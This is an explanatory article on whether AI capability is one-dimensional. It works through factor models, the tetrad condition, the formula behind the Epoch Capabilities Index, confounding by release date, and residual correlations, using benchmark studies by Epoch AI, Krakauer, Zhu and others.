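# Testing whether AI capability is one dimension: residual correlations, second factors and diverging sub-skills

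## What it means for one number to summarise AI capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs from real software projects. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so researchers have combined many scores into a single capability number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one such number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test because it should reflect a broad capability that helps with many tasks.

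The scores themselves can help show whether one number is enough. If a single quantity lies behind them, they must vary together in a particular pattern, which psychologists worked out about a century ago for mental tests on people.

Analysts start from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Most of its cells are empty, largely because benchmarks are useful for only one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate, before the top models all score near the maximum and the results no longer separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, filling about 19% of the cells. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which adds human test-takers and counts each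 reasoning-effort setting of a model separately, had scores in only 6% of the cells. An index can still compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark if each shares benchmarks with a third, because their positions relative to the third give their positions relative to each other.

People mainly use the number to track the pace of progress over periods longer than any one benchmark lasts. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. People also use the number to compare new releases with older ones. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174.

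### The one-factor model

A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that analysts infer from the way scores vary together. Suppose there is exactly one, F, and that every AI model has some amount of it. To put the benchmarks on an equal footing, analysts first standardise each column of the score matrix: they subtract the column's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has mean 0 and variance 1. The one-factor model (a "model" in the statistician's sense, meaning an equation) is then

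standardised score = loading × factor + residual

or, for benchmark 1, z₁ = λ₁F + e₁. The loading λ₁ measures how strongly scores on that benchmark depend on the factor. With standardised scores and a single factor, it equals the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. The residual e₁ holds everything else that moved the score, such as a skill that only this benchmark needs, a lucky run, a badly chosen prompt or mistakes in the answer key. If F also has variance 1 and has no correlation with the residuals, the variance of the scores divides neatly in two. A benchmark with a loading of 0.9 owes 0.9² = 81% of its variance to the factor and the other 19% to the residual.

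The equation is not testable by itself, because anyone could pick an arbitrary F and call whatever is left over the residual. It becomes testable if we also assume that the residuals on different benchmarks are uncorrelated, which psychometricians call local independence. Under this assumption, among AI models with the same value of F, those that do better than expected on a coding benchmark are no more likely than the rest to do better than expected on a mathematics benchmark, or even on a second coding benchmark.

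The pattern in the correlations follows in one step. Because the scores are standardised, the correlation between benchmarks 1 and 2 is the average, over all models, of z₁ × z₂. Writing out the product gives four terms:

(λ₁F + e₁)(λ₂F + e₂) = λ₁λ₂F² + λ₁Fe₂ + λ₂Fe₁ + e₁e₂

The average of F² is 1. The two middle terms average to zero because the factor has no correlation with the residuals, and the last term averages to zero by local independence. That leaves

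r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

So the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings on F. If it is higher, they have something in common besides F.

The assumption fails, for example, when two benchmarks are halves of the same test. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two and entering both halves would in effect give it double weight in their method. The halves share a subject, a question format and probably a scoring script, so a model that does better than expected on one will very likely do better than expected on the other. Real benchmarks are seldom halves of the same test, but many are related.

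### A worked example with four benchmarks

Take four benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying the loadings pair by pair gives every correlation that the one-factor model allows:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Benchmark 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
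| Benchmark 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

In practice the analyst sees only the correlations and has to work backwards. There are three ways to split four benchmarks into two pairs, and each way gives a product of two correlations:

- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The products are equal because each contains all four loadings exactly once (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3024). This equality is the tetrad condition of Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who invented factor analysis to argue that a single general factor underlies scores on human mental tests. Researchers can test it without first estimating the factor, by checking whether the observed correlations satisfy it within sampling noise.

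Testing the condition requires at least four benchmarks. Three benchmarks have three correlations and three loadings, so an analyst can nearly always find loadings that reproduce the correlations perfectly, and a perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the condition holds. Four benchmarks have six correlations and four loadings, which leaves two constraints that the data could violate. The 38 benchmarks used by Ho and colleagues would give 703 correlations and 38 loadings, and so 665 constraints, but too few models have been tested on both benchmarks in some pairs.

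Now suppose that benchmarks 3 and 4 both test coding, and that their correlation is 0.60 instead of 0.42. The first product becomes 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.432, while the other two stay at 0.3024. With the original loadings, the factor accounts for 0.42 of the correlation between benchmarks 3 and 4, leaving a residual correlation of 0.18. Refitting one factor to the altered table would shrink this residual by raising the loadings of the two coding benchmarks, but the factor would then predict correlations with the other two benchmarks that are too high. No set of four loadings can fit the table exactly, because a single factor requires all three products to be equal.

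### The formula behind the ECI

A straight line is a poor description of benchmark scores over a wide range of models, because scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The ECI therefore uses an S-shaped curve from item response theory (IRT), a family of methods that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

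C is the AI model's capability, and its value on the published scale is the model's ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how fast the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes better than WeirdML between models near 145, but less well between models far above or below that level.

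Despite the curve, this is still a one-factor model. Rearranging the formula into log-odds (the logarithm of the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%) gives αC − αD, a straight line in C. The slope α acts as a loading, and the difficulty D only shifts the line. Each model has the same C on every benchmark, so if one model has a higher C than another, the formula predicts a higher score for it on every benchmark. The formula cannot represent one model being better at coding and the other at reading images.

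Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, as *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes, while many AI models do the reverse. No single capability score C can therefore rank both groups correctly on both tests. An index that ranks AI models fairly well may fail when a different kind of test-taker is added. Whether capability is one-dimensional depends on both the benchmarks and the population tested, so a finding about the models of 2024 may not hold for those of 2026.

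The units are a matter of convention, because shifting all the capabilities and difficulties by the same amount, or stretching them and shrinking the slopes to match, leaves every predicted score unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that a value means nothing in isolation but holds that differences are meaningful, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, disputes that any such scale really measures AI capability, and regards the roughly straight line of the ECI and the exponential curve of another popular measure as the same picture with a transformed axis. This dispute is about how a scale is spaced, whereas the tests for one-dimensionality check whether more than one scale is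 needed. A single scale could be enough even if it is badly spaced.

Ho and colleagues originally fitted the formula by least squares, which gives a single best value for each capability, difficulty and slope. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (November 2026) replaced this with a method that gives a range of plausible values for each. The new method treats an observed score as a random draw around the expected score. The noise varies by benchmark and shrinks as the expected score nears 0% or 100%. A model's published ECI is now the average of its plausible values, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale. The method uses only benchmark scores, so release dates and computing power don't affect the result.

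Each model still has just one C. The interval reflects uncertainty about the value of C, but not about whether one number is enough to describe the model. If a model is much better at coding than at mathematics, the formula can only treat the difference as noise. It also treats the noise on each benchmark as independent, which is the local independence assumption again. If a model beats its expected score on five coding benchmarks for the same reason, the formula treats those results as five independent pieces of evidence, and the interval will probably be too narrow.

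Ho and colleagues, who built the index, write that it is "of course not the case" that a single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities. They chose a single number because it was the simplest thing to try. They name coding and multimodal understanding (handling images as well as text) as areas where the ranking of two models could reverse, and some of the index's prediction errors suggest that this happens. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate versions of the index for a few domains, including mathematics and software engineering.

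Ho and colleagues defend the number on the grounds that it works. They tested it against the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both figures, then checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in those remaining models, against a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. The samples were small, but the result is decent evidence that the index carries information beyond the average benchmark, though not that it captures everything about a model's capability.

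### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI capability is "basically one-dimensional" may mean that all the benchmarks correlate positively, that one factor explains most of the variance in scores, or that one factor explains all the variance that benchmarks share, leaving only benchmark-specific skill and noise. Only the third claim is strict one-dimensionality, and local independence and the tetrad condition test that claim.

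Some invented cases show how much the claims can differ. A common measure of "most of the variance" is the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance in the data.

| Invented set of benchmarks | All correlations positive? | Share of variance in the first principal component | Does one factor explain all the common variance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four benchmarks of the worked example | Yes | 67% | Yes |
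| The same four, with r₃₄ raised to 0.60 | Yes | 69% | No |
| Two coding and two maths benchmarks, correlating 0.8 within each subject and 0.3 across | Yes | 60% | No |
| Ten benchmarks, every pair correlating 0.1 | Yes | 19% | Yes |

Raising r₃₄ broke the one-factor pattern but increased the first component's share of the variance. The share had to rise because the component captures correlation from any source, including sources unrelated to a general factor. Even in the clean example, the component's 67% share overstates the general factor, which accounts for only 57.5% of the variance. The rest of the component's share is benchmark-specific variance included in the weighted sum.

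In the case with two subjects, a second component explains a further 30% of the variance. Anyone who checked only the signs of the correlations, or only whether the first component explained more than half the variance, would miss it. For the ten weakly related benchmarks, by contrast, one factor with a loading of about 0.32 on each explains everything they share, but they share so little that the factor would be nearly useless for predicting any single score.

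How much this matters depends on what the number is used for. A single factor that explains most of the variance may be enough to track the general pace of progress. Inferring a model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities from its overall index requires something much closer to the strict claim, along with a high loading for that skill. The strict claim is almost certainly false of any real collection of benchmarks, if only because some benchmarks resemble each other, and a test with enough models would reject it nearly every time. The useful questions are therefore how large the departures are and whether they follow recognisable skills.

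## How much of the variation in benchmark scores one factor explains

People who argue that AI capability is one-dimensional usually cite either the typical correlation between benchmarks or the share of variance that a single factor explains. Both figures tend to be high, but neither tests the one-factor model, and both depend heavily on which AI models are sampled.

### Epoch AI's correlation study

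Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks in its database, each of which had at least five models in common with every other. Rank correlations compare the order in which two benchmarks place the models and ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another only slightly better when both are in the same category.

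The methods text on the same page appears to swap the two category figures, and it gives the number of benchmarks as 15 instead of 17. Epoch AI's newsletter also gives 15, but it confirms that 0.79 is the figure within categories.

Epoch AI cites this agreement as the motivation for the ECI. It then correlated each benchmark with the index and found correlations from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are partly automatic because the same benchmarks are inputs to the index. A fairer check would leave each benchmark out of the index before comparing the two. The low end of the range is more informative, because it shows that at least one benchmark ranks models quite differently from the index even though it is one of the inputs.

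The gap between 0.68 and 0.79 is weak evidence of narrower skills, because a small gap can arise with only one factor if some categories have higher loadings than others. A median also can't show whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations, since the tetrad condition depends on the pattern among them, which a median doesn't preserve.

### Total variance and common variance

The other popular figure comes in several versions. For p standardised benchmarks, the total variance is p. The variance of the first principal component is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table (a number that any statistics package will calculate). The versions are:

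- first component's share of total variance = largest eigenvalue ÷ p
- a factor's share of total variance = sum of its squared loadings ÷ p
- first factor's share of common variance = sum of its squared loadings ÷ sum of the squared loadings on all the fitted factors

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The scores came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself. Parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors larger than those found in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, kept one factor. Its loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond down to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The squares of the ten loadings average 0.75, so the factor accounts for 75% of the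 total variance.

When an analysis fits only one factor, that factor's share of the common variance is always 100%, however badly the model fits the data. The share is informative only when the analysis includes more factors, and it then depends on how many.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much the versions can differ on the same scores. The data are again from Artificial Analysis, captured in July 2026, and cover 96 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component captured 79.4% of the total variance. Parallel analysis kept one factor, but Zhu fitted three so that the first factor's share of common variance would not be 100% by construction. The sums of squared loadings were 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, or 65% of the total. With rank correlations,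 its share of the common variance rose to 94.5%. Defensible figures for the share that one factor explains in this dataset therefore range from 65% to 100%.

The first principal component usually explains a larger share of the variance than a single common factor does, as it did in the worked example with four benchmarks. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis in effect treats all variance as common variance.

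Whichever version analysts use, a high share mostly restates a high average correlation. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at about r, the first component's share is

r + (1 − r) ÷ p

With an average correlation of 0.5, the formula gives one factor 60% of the variation for five benchmarks and 51% for forty, so shares from sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. More importantly, the formula does not test whether some pairs of benchmarks correlate more than one factor can explain.

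Several studies found a dominant factor and signs of further structure in the same data. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) attributed 65.6% of the variance on 12 tests to a general factor, but a one-factor model fitted the data poorly. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allowed up to three factors.

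The share also varies considerably between datasets. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 openly available base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants). They warned that this kind of analysis depends heavily on the models and benchmarks chosen. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained only about half the variation in the data behind the ECI. ("Claudiness" is a smaller second component on which Claude models score high.) That analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023 and models with fewer than eight scores, and it replaced missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models. It is hard to tell how much of the lower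 figure comes from a more varied set of benchmarks and how much from the estimated scores.

### Pooling models released years apart

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. This alone can produce high correlations between skills that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that four models come out each year, with these scores for coding and for reading images:

| Year | Weak at both | Better at images | Better at coding | Strong at both |
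|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2025 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2026 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

Within any year the correlation is exactly zero, because one of the two good coders is good at images and the other isn't. Across all twelve models, the yearly averages of 30, 50 and 70 contribute a variance of 267 to each skill, and the differences within years contribute another 100. The two skills share only the variance from the yearly averages, so their correlation is 267 ÷ 367 = 0.73. The rank correlation is 0.74, about the same as the median in Epoch AI's study.

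If ten skills improved at this pace and were all unrelated to one another within each year, every pair would correlate at 0.73 in the pooled data, and the first component would capture 75% of the total variance. The correlations would also satisfy the tetrad condition exactly, because they would all be equal, but the single factor behind them would be the release year. Passing a strict test of one-dimensionality on pooled data therefore doesn't show that the skills are correlated among models of the same age.

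Real capability estimates do correlate strongly with release date. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), another paper by Zhu, the rank correlation was 0.88 across 757 models. Epoch AI warns about the problem in its own study. Its scores for METR's time horizon cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and within so narrow a range some of the rankings may differ between benchmarks.

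This difficulty hardly arises in the human studies that the method comes from. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists sample people from a natural population, while developers design each AI model to improve on its predecessors. Models also share much of their training data, which could itself cause correlations.

### Removing the effect of date or size

An analyst can control for release date by restricting the sample to models from one period. Or they can keep all the models, predict each benchmark's scores from release date, and correlate the residuals, meaning how much better or worse each model did than predicted. In the invented example, either method reduces the correlation to zero. The analyst can control for model size or training compute instead of date.

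Researchers who made such adjustments to real scores found that the correlations fell but remained substantial:

| Study | Sample | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer | 22 models, 4 benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 93% | 81% |
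| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 subtasks | Number of parameters | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu | 89 separate models, 12 benchmarks | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |

In Krakauer's five-benchmark data, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark. After adjusting for release date, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before the adjustment, but that figure appears to be the average for a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component that explains 90% of the variance across five benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the true fall was probably larger.

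Kearns has by far the biggest sample, made up of open models' scores on subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles about such things as logic, sarcasm and shuffled objects. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve from each model's number of parameters to its score on each subtask, then correlated the residuals. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance in a subtask. Removing the effect of size reduced the largest eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19. The result may not apply to the leading commercial models, because the sample includes only open models tested on one kind of puzzle.

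Zhu's estimates are much less certain. The 95% interval for the 14.9-point drop runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop, so the data are consistent with release date making no difference to the share. The result also depends on how Zhu treats models that appear at several reasoning settings (last two rows of the table). Training compute was known for only 58 configurations. Among those, adjusting for release date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap, since later models tend to be larger. The share is also a ratio, so it may have risen again because adding compute to the adjustment shrank the smaller factors proportionally more than the first factor.

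This evidence suggests that the invented example is too extreme. Models that do better than expected for their age or size on one benchmark still tend to do so on others.

Correlations shrink whenever the range of capability shrinks, even if there is only one factor, so the falls in the table don't show how much of the general factor was spurious. Suppose that one capability contributes a variance of 4 to each benchmark and noise contributes 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. In a sample with half the spread in capability, the variance from capability is 1, the noise is unchanged, and the correlation is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Later models may also be better because their general capability has increased, in which case adjusting for date removes part of what the analyst wanted to measure. Zhu acknowledges that the adjustment removes real improvement. The adjusted figures are the relevant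 ones for a buyer choosing between models released at about the same time, but they understate how well one number tracks progress over several years.

Restricting the sample also leaves very few models. Krakauer's four periods contain between three and eight models each, too few to establish the change in the first component that the paper reports from one period to the next. With three models, two components will always explain all the variation. Two unrelated benchmarks will show a correlation above 0.71 or below -0.71 in about one in twenty samples of eight models. With five models, the minimum overlap in Epoch AI's study, that threshold rises to 0.88.

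Adjusting for date avoids discarding models, but it works only if the trend has the right shape. Zhu subtracted a linear trend, although an S-shaped curve fit the relation between date and the first factor slightly better. Any curvature that a linear trend doesn't capture stays in the residuals of all the benchmarks, where it looks like a common factor.

### Which scores and benchmarks enter the data

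*GardenBench* (2026) says that developers commonly publish results selectively, and that outside testers have sometimes reported lower scores than a model's creators did. Usually the two scores can't be compared, because only one party has reported a result. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), this was true of 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs.

Selective reporting can make skills look more closely related than they are. If the developers of the twelve invented models published only scores above the average for the year, the models that are strong at only one skill would have one published score each, and the models that are weak at both would have none. Only the three models that are strong at both would count towards the correlation. One scores 40 on both skills, one 60 and one 80, so the correlation would be 1. Selection can also lower correlations, because the range of capability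 is narrower when only the best models of one generation have published scores.

Epoch AI's own tests and independent leaderboards report results whether or not they are favorable to a model, which Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes as its main protection against cherry-picking. The *FAQ* also acknowledges that relying only on developers' figures could bias the index. Of the 59 entries in Epoch AI's current *Included benchmarks* list, 14 use scores from developers.

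The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the choice of scores. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used, and on which models don't yet score near the maximum. Developers train their models to do well on widely used benchmarks, so skills may rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention, which would be another source of bias.

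A narrow selection of benchmarks can miss abilities that image tests measure. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test from human intelligence research. Scores on it correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be above 0.6, so this is only a hint. But larger analyses tend to leave such tests out. Zhu excluded MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark in the set that tests image understanding, because requiring a score on it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to 66 at most. Researchers who need complete data will often have to drop the less common kinds of benchmark first, and those are the most likely to reveal a second dimension.

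## Correlations between benchmarks that remain once the main factor is removed

A one-factor model predicts every correlation between two benchmarks. The most direct way to test it is to subtract those predictions from the observed correlations and see what is left. For benchmarks 1 and 2,

residual correlation = observed correlation − implied correlation = r₁₂ − λ₁λ₂

The table of these differences for all pairs is the residual correlation matrix. If one factor is enough, every entry should be zero apart from sampling noise. A positive entry means two benchmarks share something besides the factor, and a negative entry means they are less correlated than the factor implies.

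In the worked example with four benchmarks, suppose that the two coding benchmarks, with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, correlate at 0.62 instead of the 0.42 that the factor implies. The residual correlation is then 0.20. This understates how closely the two are linked, because the factor leaves only part of each benchmark's variance unexplained: 1 − 0.7² = 51% for benchmark 3 and 1 − 0.6² = 64% for benchmark 4. The partial correlation rescales the residual to that remaining variance:

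partial correlation = 0.20 ÷ √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.35

The two coding benchmarks would therefore correlate at 0.35 among models with the same value of the factor. Rescaling the residual correlation to a partial correlation matters most when the factor is strong. If the factor explained 90% of the variance in both benchmarks, a residual correlation of 0.05 would give a partial correlation of 0.5.

The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) summarises the matrix as the square root of the average squared residual. Here it is √(0.20² ÷ 6) = 0.08 across the six pairs. (Some programs also count the zeros on the table's diagonal, which lowers it to 0.06.) A common rule of thumb is to accept a model if its SRMR is below about 0.08. The SRMR does not show where the misfit lies, since six residuals of 0.08 produce the same value as a single residual of 0.20.

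So far the example has kept the original loadings, which a real analyst wouldn't know. Fitting one factor to the altered table by least squares gives loadings of 0.85, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.68, and a different set of residuals:

| Pair | Observed | Implied | Residual | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.65 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| 3 and 4 (both coding) | 0.62 | 0.53 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
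| 1 and 3 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

Because the fitted factor has moved towards coding, benchmarks 1 and 2 now also have a positive residual, although only the original factor connects them. Their partial correlation is the highest in the table. The SRMR has fallen to about 0.055, well within the rule of thumb. A reader would probably infer from the table that there are two groups of benchmarks when there is only one. Residuals can therefore show that one factor is not enough and still mislead readers about which benchmarks are responsible.

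### Correlating prediction errors

An index like the ECI predicts scores with an S-shaped curve, so analysts work with prediction errors instead of subtracting a simple product of loadings. For each AI model and benchmark, the error is the actual score minus the score the curve predicts from the model's estimated capability. The correlation across models between the errors on two benchmarks is called Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen proposed in 1984 for pairs of test questions.

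Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017) explain in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* that Q3 tends to be slightly negative even when the one-factor model is correct, although local independence suggests it should be about zero. One reason is that the analyst has to use an estimate of ability instead of the true value. They also found that published thresholds for how high Q3 must be to indicate a problem range from 0.1 to 0.7.

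### The case for reasoning and execution groups

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer used partial correlations to argue that AI models have specialised despite a strong general factor. The score matrix covers 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with scores in 246 of its 546 cells. The models' developers reported most of the scores themselves.

The core analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond. The first principal component captures 90% of the variance, and its weights on the five benchmarks are nearly equal, ranging from 0.44 to 0.46.

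Krakauer then divided the models by release date. On the five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the next six months. Without GPQA, its share on the other four benchmarks rose from 79% among models released before March 2023 to 92%, then fell to 80% and finally to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers pursuing different designs, including reasoning at length before answering and using tools.

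Krakauer argues that improvement over time can't explain the fall from 92% to 77%, because models improve very little within a six-month period. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, so its models had more time to spread out. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which leaves less room for models to differ on the easier benchmarks. Either difference could have weakened the correlations even if models hadn't specialised. When Krakauer instead added models one by one in order of release, the share on four benchmarks stayed above 90% throughout.

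Krakauer also found that the direction of the first component, meaning how it weights the five benchmarks, turned by 6.4 degrees when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 joined the sample. Krakauer interprets this as a change in what general intelligence means for AI. However, removing DeepSeek V3 alone from the full set of 19 models turns the component by 5.6 degrees, so a single model accounts for much of the effect.

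The argument for groups comes from removing the first component and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten partial correlations were negative, and their mean was −0.24:

| Pair | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA | +0.59 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.53 |
| MMLU and GSM8K | +0.01 |
| MMLU and GPQA | −0.15 |
| MMLU and MATH | −0.35 |
| MMLU and HumanEval | −0.40 |
| HumanEval and GPQA | −0.68 |
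| GSM8K and GPQA | −0.80 |

The mean implies that the other two pairs, MATH with GSM8K and MATH with HumanEval, average about −0.58. Krakauer infers a reasoning group (MATH and GPQA) and an execution group (GSM8K and HumanEval), with MMLU on its own. He also reads the negative values as trade-offs, in which models gain in one area at the expense of another.

### Why the correlations would be negative anyway

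Krakauer calculated the residuals by projecting the first principal component out of the standardised scores. Suppose that all p benchmarks correlate equally with one another, as they would if a single factor lay behind them and they all had the same loading. The component then weights them equally, and projecting it out amounts to subtracting each model's own average from each of its scores. Call the remainders d₁, d₂ and so on. For every model,

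d₁ + d₂ + … + dₚ = 0

because deviations from an average always cancel. A sum that is always zero has no variance. Its variance is also the total of p variances, one for each benchmark, and p(p − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair. By symmetry all the variances have the same value V and all the covariances the same value C, so

pV + p(p − 1)C = 0

and the correlation between any two remainders is

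C ÷ V = −1 ÷ (p − 1)

For five benchmarks, the remaining correlation is −0.25 however strongly the benchmarks correlated originally, whether at 0.9 or at 0.1.

Psychologists have known this result for decades. Clemans (1966) proved it in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* for ipsative scores, which express each of a person's traits relative to that person's own average. Clemans also cites the psychologist J. P. Guilford's observation that about two-thirds of the correlations on the Kuder inventory, a partly ipsative test, were negative.

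The weights in Krakauer's data are so nearly equal that the formula should hold almost exactly, and one factor would produce the observed mean of −0.24. The mean is therefore not evidence of trade-offs. With four benchmarks, the expected mean is −0.33 in any period, so Krakauer's finding that four of the six pairs in the four-benchmark set were negative in both middle periods is not evidence either, although he takes it as a sign of a genuine trade-off.

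Removing the first principal component can create negative correlations between benchmarks, which fitting a common factor avoids. Suppose five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.875. A common factor implies exactly 0.875 for each pair and leaves no residual. The first principal component captures 90% of the variance and implies a correlation of 0.90, because it also absorbs some of the variance specific to each benchmark. This leaves a residual of −0.025 for every pair. Dividing that by the 10% of variance that remains gives a partial correlation of −0.25.

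Q3 has a similar bias because the capability estimate comes from the same scores it is then used to predict. Yen put Q3's expected value at about −1/(n − 1) for n questions, as quoted in *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors. In the nine-question scale that Christensen and colleagues analysed, the average Q3 was −0.12, close to the −0.125 that the formula gives.

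### What evidence for groups survives

The individual values are more informative than their mean, but with only 19 models their sampling error is large. If the true partial correlation for every pair were −0.25, about 95% of samples of this size would give a value between −0.63 and 0.23 for a given pair, and eight or nine of the ten pairs would typically be negative, compared with the seven Krakauer found. These estimates assume that the models are independent, which is optimistic when several come from the same developer.

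Even so, the values of 0.59 and 0.53 are well above that range, and those for GPQA with GSM8K and with HumanEval are below it. A single factor could produce one of the positive values if some benchmarks are noisier than others. Suppose the factor explains 98% of the variance in two benchmarks and 80% in the other three. The first component then captures 90% of the variance, with weights between 0.44 and 0.46, as in Krakauer's data. The partial correlation between the two less noisy benchmarks is 0.48, although they share only the factor. But when the weights are nearly equal, unequal noise can't produce the pattern Krakauer found, in which two separate pairs are positively correlated and all four correlations between the pairs are negative.

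Krakauer's date-adjusted correlations support the same split, and they don't have the built-in negative bias because he didn't remove a component from them. After the adjustment, GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.90, and MATH and GPQA at 0.86. The four correlations between one pair and the other averaged about 0.56. This violates the tetrad condition, since 0.90 × 0.86 = 0.77, while the products of the correlations between the pairs are about 0.3.

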